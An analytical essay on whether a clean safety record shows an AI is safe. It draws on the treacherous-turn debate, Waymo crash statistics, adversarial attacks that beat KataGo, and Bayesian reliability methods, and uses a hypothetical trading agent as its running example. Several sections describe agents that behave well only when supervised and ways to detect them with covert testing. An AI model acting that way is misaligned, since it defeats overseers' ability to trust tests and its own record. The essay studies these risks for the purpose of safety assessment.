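If a dangerous AI would also behave well, no amount of good behavior seems to be evidence that an AI is safe. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, thinks this is a serious problem for Bostrom and compares it with a dispute about God.

The problem of evil starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying in a forest fire with nobody around. A good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering, so such cases seem to be evidence against God. Skeptical theists reply that humans know too little about what goods are possible to infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems pointless. Danaher argues that Bostrom reasons in the same way when he denies that we can infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe in tests.

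Critics of skeptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a badly injured child in the woods should obviously help, but a skeptical theist can't be sure that the suffering isn't necessary for some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem with the treacherous turn. An AI could hide its abilities as well as its aims, so for all we know, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson could already be dangerous and waiting to act.

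Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this. The first is that we should reject, or at least modify, the idea of the treacherous turn because it commits us to absurd beliefs. Engineers rely on testing all the time, and it has served them reasonably well. Doubting it for AI is like David Hume's doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow, but applied to a single technology. The second is that a treacherous turn is possible and Bostrom isn't worried enough about it. If we really can't learn from tests, we should shut down all AI research now and hope it isn't too late.

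He wants both sides to say how plausible a scenario must be before it counts, and he doesn't choose between them. He thinks concern about AI risk can be legitimate even if his criticism is right.

I think the charge succeeds against anyone who raises the treacherous turn for every AI system, whatever it does and however it learned, but not against suspicion that has a specific ground. If a restaurant knows the date of its hygiene inspection, a spotless kitchen on that day is weak evidence about the rest of the year. Unlike someone who doubts that the sun will rise, the inspector has a reason to think the test conditions affected the result, and can address the problem by turning up unannounced.

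### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models have shown some deception. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers can work on before release and throughout use. They point out that defenders have advantages because they can examine a system's internals, use AI to detect deception, and rely on several layers of protection, many of which don't depend on the AI.

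Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. For comparison, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation probably wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

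Some small studies support their optimism about engineering. *Parenting* (2019) tested a training method in which agents get human feedback only on what a supervisor sees, so they don't learn that a shortcut goes unpunished when the supervisor is absent. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent still behaved well in 96 of 100 trials and walked into a wall in the other four. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to identify Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive, so the tools that help a system play can also help detect its deception.

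Their argument is weaker where it relies on systems earning trust in stages. Early trials filter out clumsy systems, but a conditional agent passes every trial that it can distinguish from real use. Their other defenses avoid this weakness because examining a network's internals or capping its position from outside doesn't rely on its past conduct. But then safety depends on those defenses, and the clean record adds little. Calling the remaining task an "engineering problem" also doesn't mean that anybody has solved it. Ofria faced an engineering problem too, and the obvious first repair failed.

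### A sign that would justify suspicion

To justify setting aside the safety record of past automation, people need a sign of strategic competence that they can look for and might not find. The most direct sign is that a system behaves differently when its supervision changes but everything relevant to the task stays the same.

Leike and colleagues suggest a way to measure this. Mutual information is a number that expresses how much one variable reveals about another. For an agent's actions *a* and the state of supervision *s*, it is

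I = Σ p(a, s) · log₂ [p(a, s) ÷ (p(a) · p(s))], summed over all combinations of a and s

If the agent acts the same way in both states, I is zero. If it always takes the long path when watched and the shortcut when unwatched, and the two states are equally common, I is one bit, the maximum for two states. They propose penalizing agents for this quantity during training. They also suggest random inspections, so that an agent always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching.

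The trading firm could run its own version. On randomly chosen days it could switch off every sign of monitoring that reaches the agent and secretly record the orders anyway. Suppose it again starts with a 10% suspicion that the agent is conditional, and thinks that such an agent would break a rule on one in five days when it appeared to be unwatched. After 20 clean days of secret recording, the suspicion should drop to about 0.1%, because a conditional agent would have only a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of passing. *Twenty days of this kind tell the firm more about conditional behavior than 1,000 days of open supervision.*

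The hard part is removing every sign of a test. In a replay, the agent's orders don't move the prices, so an agent trained in both settings could learn to trade honestly in replays and manipulate prices in live markets. The firm should also keep the secret days out of training. If it discards each agent that fails and trains another until one passes, it could select for agents that behave well only when tested, as happened in Ofria's experiment.

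Another sign is a mismatch between test results and what happens outside the test. At first, Ofria had no evidence from inside the programs. He saw that mutants kept passing the speed test while the population kept getting faster, which couldn't both be right. For a trading agent, the mismatch might be clean surveillance reports alongside profits that its known strategies can't explain, or alongside prices that keep moving in its favor just after it buys.

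With these signs, we can address Danaher's concern for most narrow systems. If a system gets no information about supervision, and supervision never affected its training or selection, we have no particular reason to suspect that it behaves differently when supervised, and its record can count as evidence of safety in the ordinary way. Bostrom fears that a superintelligence might see through any covert test, but a narrow system can react only to cues in its inputs, and its owners control many of those inputs.

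One condition the firm can't safely vary is whether it can still stop the agent. Bostrom's AI turns against humans only when their opposition no longer matters, and a test can't recreate that situation without creating the danger. For the trading agent, the firm can avoid the situation by keeping the off switch, like the position cap, outside the agent.

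## Using learned systems in service as closer evidence

Trading bots, autopilots and worms mostly follow rules that people wrote. An assessor who finds them too different from superhuman narrow AI can look instead at learned narrow systems already in use. Few of these have operated long enough, in settings where a mistake can kill someone, to have a useful safety record. Waymo's driverless taxis are an exception, and their software relies heavily on neural networks trained on driving data because nobody could write a rule for every situation on the road.

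### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. The Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, matched to Waymo's driving by location, road type and vehicle type.

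Waymo had significantly fewer crashes on all three outcomes tested: any reported injury, an airbag going off, and a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes that injured someone were 96% rarer (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026:

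| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row means about 3 crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could easily have made such a small count somewhat higher or lower. A standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

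Errors in the benchmark are a bigger worry than chance. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while people often don't call the police. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.56 and Waymo still has about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day.

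The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, used another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower (60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

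The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for the mileage, since no national rule requires companies to report it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types instead of the rates, and its findings on intersections and single-car crashes are consistent with the IIHS study's. Insurance claims are also consistent with that study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the average driver. The differences were nearly as large when Waymo was compared with people driving the newest cars.

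The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, so at the same rate Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one. Waymo had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of the same result.

### How far the driving record carries

Measured by several methods with different weaknesses, a learned system driving in traffic and among pedestrians hurts fewer people than the drivers it replaces. This is the best evidence in the debate for continuity with past automation. It shows that a system is not necessarily unsafe because it learned its behavior and nobody can read its weights.

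One learned driving system's good record doesn't show that such systems are safe as a class. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Using "driverless cars in San Francisco" as the reference class would have meant averaging two fleets with very different safety records.

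Waymo's record is also limited as evidence. The company approves each new version of the software before release, so the 271 million miles are evidence about a series of tested versions and the process that approved them. A car can do little except steer, brake, accelerate and signal. The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result shows that Waymo is safer than the average driver, but not whether it is safer than the best drivers.

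Waymo expects its release process to produce similar results in new places. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to future locations or to other companies. Their data also show that a new place is hard to judge early. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Waymo's figures for Austin now cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes, though this is a different measure from the one Teoh and colleagues used.

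Aviation offers a second case, in which regulators and industry accepted logic that no person wrote line by line. For decades, airliners have carried TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Its rules had become too complex to adapt easily, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). The designers of its successor, ACAS X, replaced them with a large table of numbers. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains how the table comes about:

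1. Engineers define the possible states of an encounter, such as the aircraft's relative height and climb rates.
2. They model how each possible advisory would change the state, and set costs for collisions and for unnecessary alerts.
3. An algorithm called dynamic programming works backward in time from the end of the encounter and calculates the expected cost of every advisory in every state.
4. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

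Suppose, using invented numbers, that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 5. If the chance of a near-collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 20 points without an alert and 6 with one, so the system warns the crew. If the chance without an alert is only 0.3%, the expected penalty without one is 3 points, which is less than the 5-point penalty for an alert, so the system does not issue one.

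RTCA, which develops US aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018. ACAS X is optimized against a model of how aircraft move and doesn't learn from experience, so it is a looser match than Waymo. It is also very restricted. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict". The advisories all concern vertical movement, and the pilot carries them out.

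*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how the developers of ACAS X used reinforcement learning to search simulated encounters for the most likely ways a prototype could still allow a near-collision. Such cases would turn up very slowly in ordinary flying.

### The flaw in KataGo

A similar search has exposed weaknesses in KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and looked almost unbeatable. It was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose to attack it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

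The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for its output in any position. It played weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too early and repeated the attack. The new adversary exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group because KataGo didn't detect the threat in time.

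| KataGo's search per move | How strong KataGo is | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | About a top-100 European player | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 steps | Much stronger than the best humans | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 10 million steps | Far beyond that | 72% |

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

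From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to repair the flaw by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the resulting networks and found them still exploitable. A new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games with a different trick, which made KataGo repeatedly give away two stones. KataGo searched only 512 steps per move in those games, and the trick worked less well when it searched much further. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so later versions may well be harder to beat.

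A long record of strength in ordinary play had not revealed these flaws. Suppose a fatal pattern comes up by chance in one game in ten million. A program that plays a million ordinary games has a 90% chance of never encountering it, but an opponent who knows the pattern can steer toward it in every game.

This limits what a trading firm can learn from Waymo's record. Other drivers make mistakes, but hardly any of them gain from making a Waymo crash, whereas rival traders gain directly from the agent's errors. A defender of continuity can fairly reply that KataGo's losses hurt nobody, and that the attackers practiced on a private copy, which a firm would never hand out. But secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, because the same adversary also beat other Go programs it had never trained against.

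### Earning trust in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most serious flaws to show up before a system is used in critical contexts, because it first has to show "reliable performance in less critical contexts". Waymo's growth fits that pattern. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and the company added San Francisco and Los Angeles during that period.

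Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo with three less careful companies. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. Both dropped out. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to commercial success, partly because regulators could revoke a company's license. This mechanism is believable, though four companies are a small sample.

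As a description of how organizations behave, this is optimistic. It works better as a procedure, with three rules:

1. Raise one feature at a time, such as the range of actions, the freedom to adapt or the amount of money at stake.
2. State the pass condition before the stage begins.
3. Keep the record of each stage separate.

For the trading agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the firm changes | Pass condition, set in advance |
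|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frozen agent, two order types, small position cap | 299 trading days without breaching the loss limit |
| 2 | Position cap ten times higher | The same, and effects on prices stay within the range the firm predicted |
| 3 | More order types | The same, and a hired team can't trick the agent into large losses |
| 4 | Monthly retraining | A set number of new versions pass every earlier test |

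The figure is 299 because an agent that breached its limit on one day in a hundred would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 days without a breach (0.99²⁹⁹). The firm has to choose the number beforehand because otherwise a manager could stop counting after a lucky stretch or dismiss a breach as a special case.

If the firm raised the cap and added order types in the same week, and losses then doubled, it wouldn't know which change to reverse. Raising one feature at a time still tests combinations, since each stage keeps the earlier changes.

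Separate records for each stage matter because early stages are long and uneventful. Suppose the agent has 299 clean days in stage 1 and then breaches its limit once in the first 20 days of stage 2. The pooled rate is one breach in 319 days, which greatly understates the stage 2 rate of one in 20.

Stage 3 includes a hired team because of KataGo. If nobody tries to beat the agent, the stage tests only its ordinary play. Ideally the team would train its own adversary against a copy of the agent and try again after every repair, since KataGo's first repairs left other weaknesses.

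### Where the stages fail

Sometimes the test at an early stage is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. In old records this revealed which patients had sepsis, but for a new patient the information didn't exist yet. More validation on the same records would have increased confidence in the tool without exposing this flaw.

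Competition also creates pressure to skip stages, because stages 1 to 3 would take about three and a half years and a rival could launch in a month. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety are very common in the history of industry, from steamboats to meatpacking. They argue that such races happen when companies can make others bear the consequences of poor safety, and that regulation ends them by making the companies bear those consequences themselves. This works well for cars, because a crash can usually be traced to a particular car. They concede that it has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. Trading looks more like social media, since investigators have struggled to attribute market crashes to any one trader.

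Even for cars, the correction came only after accidents. Uber's self-driving program suffered its decisive setback after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's after the accident in San Francisco.

Some harms also appear only at full scale. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. That kind of growth is easy to predict from a small trial, but harm that grows faster than the fleet is much harder to predict. A driverless car that stops at a dead traffic light blocks one lane, but if a power cut stops a thousand of them at once, ambulances can't get through. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a worse case, an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They treat this as a problem of concentrated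 power and recommend decentralization.

A small trial of the trading agent can't show what happens when it makes a third of all trades, or when twenty firms run copies of it. Simulation can help, but only as far as the simulated traders behave like real ones. The firm can limit its own agent's market share in advance, but an exchange or regulator would have to limit the combined share of all the copies, because no single firm can see how many there are.

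Finally, a strategically competent agent might behave well only in the early stages. The firm can hide some signs of a trial, but the agent needs to know its position cap to trade sensibly, and it can infer the stage from the cap.

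## Calculating what the old record is worth

The firm's risk manager eventually has to tell the board how likely the trading agent is to cause a catastrophe. The board needs a number, because it can't weigh a vague resemblance to the firm's old bots against the expected profit. To calculate one, the manager has to state how much the agent resembles those bots, and the board can then see which parts of the estimate come from the bots' record and which are the manager's guesses. Nobody has counted the system-years behind trading bots, so every figure below for the bots and the agent is illustrative.

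### The rule of three

Suppose ordinary trading bots have run for 100,000 system-years without a catastrophe. The observed rate is zero, but a small true rate could easily have produced the same record. If each system-year carries a chance *p* of catastrophe, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the true rate were above 3 in 100,000, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3 in 100,000 the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call the 3/*n* shortcut the rule of three.

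*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular disastrous complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 1%.

The bound applies to the new agent only if the agent is the same kind of system as the bots. Even then, a rate within the bound could mean a lot of risk. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 3 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one that year would be 26%. The record is no evidence that the rate is that high, but it is too short to rule that out.

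### Discounting the record

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to reuse patients from an old trial who resemble the new ones but not perfectly. The statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed a method called the power prior, which *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* reviews. The researcher raises the likelihood of the old data (the chance of seeing those data at a given rate) to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

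belief about p after the old data ∝ initial belief × (likelihood of the old data)ʷ

Here *w* is the discount weight. For a clean record the likelihood is (1 − p)ⁿ, and raising it to the power *w* gives (1 − p)ʷⁿ, so the weight multiplies the exposure. At a weight of 0.01, the bots' 100,000 system-years count as 1,000 and the upper bound rises to 3 in 1,000. At a weight of 0, the record provides no bound.

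One reason to discount the old record is that the old and new cases differ. Another is that a very large old data set can swamp a small new one, a reason given in *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, which used one study to inform the analysis of another. Suppose the agent causes a catastrophe within its first 100 system-years. A common estimate of a rate is (events + 1) ÷ (years + 2), which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. If the firm pools the agent's record with the full record of the bots, the estimate is only 2 ÷ 100,102, or about 2 in 100,000. If it gives the bots' record a weight of 0.01, the estimate is about 2 in 1,000. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the same effect in engineering, where the experience needed to correct the estimate is usually unavailable.

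A discount weight makes the old record count for less but still assumes that the bots and the agent share one rate. The manager may instead believe that the agent is probably just like the old bots but might be a different kind of system, with a rate a thousand times higher.

### Two kinds of system

A simple model for that belief is

risk = q × old rate + (1 − q) × new rate

where *q* is the probability that the agent belongs with the old bots, and the new rate is the catastrophe rate if it doesn't. Suppose the manager is 90% sure that it belongs. The old rate is about 1 in 100,000, which is what the estimate above gives for 100,000 clean years. For the new rate the manager guesses 1 in 100. Then

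0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001009

The risk is about 1 in 1,000 per system-year, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. If the bots' clean record were ten times as long, the old rate would fall to 1 in a million and the total to 0.0010009, which is less than 1% lower. Even an old rate of zero would leave a risk of 0.001. More years of bot trading can lower the old rate, but they can't reduce the manager's doubt about whether that rate applies to the agent, because they are evidence only about the bots.

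In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the same formula to scientific reports on disasters. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They think one in a thousand may be too low for the chance of a flaw, since an analysis of medical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones.

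Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw can also mean the true risk is lower than reported. But when the reported figure is already close to zero, almost any other figure is higher.

The same calculation applies when engineers certify safety-critical systems. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 in 10 million flights, and the other 10% on 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces an accident risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add that proving a lower accident rate for the good models with the same confidence wouldn't reduce the worst-case risk of early flights.

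### Evidence that lowers the floor

The floor under the risk is (1 − q) × new rate, so the firm has to raise *q* or reduce the new rate.

Tests aimed at the differences between the agent and the bots can change *q*, though a test can raise *q* only if a different result would have lowered it. Suppose a hired team attacks the agent, and the firm thinks an agent of the dangerous kind would fail this test 80% of the time and an ordinary one 5% of the time. If the agent passes, *q* rises from 90% to about 98% and the risk falls to roughly 2 in 10,000. If it fails, *q* drops to 36% and the risk rises to about 6 in 1,000.

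The agent's own clean record also lowers the estimated risk. In the example, 500 system-years without a catastrophe reduce it from about 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 100,000, because a system with a rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 1% chance of such a record. An extra 900,000 clean years from the old bots would lower the estimate very little by comparison.

This works so well only because the example fixes the new rate at 1 in 100. If the dangerous kind of agent had a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same 500 years would cut the risk by only a third. Bishop and colleagues allow for this by letting the worst-case rate change as accident-free operation rules out the highest values. In their example, an assessor starts with 80% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. The assessor needs 1,000 uses without an accident to believe in an expected rate of even 1 in 10,000. If an agent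 behaves well only under supervision, its supervised record doesn't change *q* at all.

Limits outside the agent can lower the new rate. If a position cap reduces it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the floor drops tenfold, whichever kind of system the agent turns out to be. Strigini recommends "backup claims" for the same reason. A manufacturer might be able to show that accidents will stay below 1 in 10,000 even if its main claim of 1 in 10 million is wrong. Regulators wouldn't need this extra evidence if the main claim were certain, but Strigini thinks they are right to want it.

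### Could the firm just test for longer?

The firm might prefer to ignore the old bots and test the agent until the result is convincing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this fails for very strict requirements. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

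t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Civil airliners have to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight-hours. A system would need a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure.

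Littlewood and Strigini also considered experience with similar products and identified two sources of error. The known products are only a sample, and the new product may not belong to the same population. Correcting for the second error would require a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and they wrote that "No such measure exists." Even if a development method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, an assessor with no other information should still give the next project a 1 in 12 chance of failing. Combining several sorts of evidence justifies more confidence, but not dramatically more.

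Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that this message still held twenty years later. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but then doubts about the simulation became the limit. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that people cited them as having set a fixed numerical ceiling, when they had meant that the ceiling depends on the system and on what evidence can be collected about it.

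Prior confidence can replace some of the testing if the assessor can justify that confidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives figures for driverless cars. To be 95% confident that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average US driver, a company needs 275 million miles without a fatality. This figure again follows from the rule of three, and is slightly more than Waymo's total driverless mileage up to June 2026. If the company were already 90% sure that its cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles without a fatality would be enough.

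### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ordinary Bayesian calculations require an assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend such a detailed belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid the groundwork for an alternative now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that this system fails at most once in 10,000 uses", and then calculates the worst result that any detailed belief consistent with them could give.

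Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use this to carry confidence from an old system to a new one. Suppose the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 uses and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst case puts the remaining 10% on a system that fails every time:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

An expected failure rate of 10% is far too pessimistic, but passing a few tests lowers the new system's expected rate quickly. If the assessor is only 99% sure of the old system's rate, the worst case starts slightly higher, at 11%, but falls to about 0.5% after ten tests without a failure and to just over 0.1% after 1,000. It never falls below the old system's 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, unless the assessor has some reason to think that both systems might be perfect.

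One of their results, surprisingly, is that even an assessor who is *certain* that the new system is no worse can't safely reuse the old system's range of likely failure rates. Suppose the old system was either perfect or failed every time, with equal probability. One successful test would prove it perfect. Suppose its replacement is either perfect or fails once in 1,000 uses. The replacement is at least as good in both cases, but we would learn almost nothing about it from one successful test, because the improvement has made any faults rarer and therefore harder to find.

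A very long old record can increase the amount of new testing required. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, calculate how many miles a driverless car must cover in a new city, given its clean record in another. As the old record grows, the number of new miles first falls and then rises without limit. This is because the closer to perfect the car seems in the old city, the harder it is for it to do "no worse" in the new one, and the calculation puts more and more weight on the possibility that it does much worse.

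*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through an example in which the same car drives in the same city in summer instead of winter. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving in the example. Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, a discount weight of roughly 0.12, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. It would be hard to justify a higher weight for replacing a bot's written rules with a trained network, which is a much larger change.

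The method also requires a reason to believe that the new system is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues list several, such as fixing known defects, moving to a less stressful environment, or adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. Training a new agent from scratch fits none of these. The firm may have good evidence that the agent trades better than the bots, but the dispute is over whether it is no more likely to cause a catastrophe.

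Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a result is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. The usual model assumes that failures are independent, and small departures from that assumption can change the results significantly.

### Are these numbers just guesses?

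A skeptical board member could say that the manager made up *q*, the discount weight and the new rate, and that multiplying guesses together only makes them look scientific. Some engineers reject such calculations altogether. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect regard probabilities for design faults as "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of existential risk from AI on similar grounds.

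The inputs *are* guesses. But the board has to decide whether to switch the agent on, and refusing to calculate doesn't remove the guesses from that decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI risk in general: if doing nothing is itself one of the options, people have to work with rough expert judgments. The sensible response is to try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. This table shows the risk per 100,000 system-years, with the old rate fixed at 1:

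| Probability that the agent belongs with the old bots (q) | New rate 1 in 100 | New rate 1 in 1,000 | New rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 501 | 51 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 101 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 11 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose the board will accept a risk of at most 20. Someone who is 99% sure that the agent belongs with the bots can approve it at any of these new rates. Someone who is 90% sure can approve it only if the new rate is 1 in 1,000 or lower. That person's next step is to find out how much damage an unusual agent could do, perhaps by testing the position cap, and nobody at the meeting needs to research the old bots further.

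The old record does matter in the bottom right corner of the table, because the doubt contributes almost nothing to the risk there. A record ten times as long would cut that risk from 1.0 to about 0.1. People who see strong continuity with past automation can therefore rely on the record, but only if they can defend a *q* of about 99.9%.

The discount weight needs the same treatment. Weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 give upper bounds of 3 in 10,000, 3 in 1,000 and 3 in 100. If the board would accept 3 in 10,000 but reject 3 in 100, it can't decide from the record alone.

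### When to refuse a number

The manager should refuse to give a single figure if defensible inputs lead to opposite decisions and no feasible test would narrow their range. The manager should also refuse if nobody can estimate the record's exposure even roughly, as with computer worms, or if the record would look equally clean whether or not the agent was dangerous.

Declining to estimate a system's failure rate doesn't make the system safe enough to use. Aviation guidance has long set no numerical targets for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods for estimating them aren't trustworthy. It relies on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient for the strictest requirements. They described a more cautious policy in the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines never let a safety case assume that critical software fails less often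 than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection than that has to get it from separate safety systems. The trading firm could set a similar ceiling on the reliability it assumes for its agent, and make its outside limits strong enough that safety doesn't depend on the agent doing better.

### Common errors

The easiest way to cheat is to choose the weight after seeing the result. If the board wants an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, the manager can work backward to a weight of 0.03 and then think of reasons for choosing it. Salako and colleagues call choosing assumptions for their favorable results "an unethical and dangerous practice". The manager should write down the weight and the reasons for it before anyone runs the calculation, and preferably ask someone with no stake in the launch to choose it.

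Another error is to feed upper bounds into further calculations as if they were estimates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several rule-of-three figures. This can lead a firm to reject the safer of two systems because that system has a shorter record.

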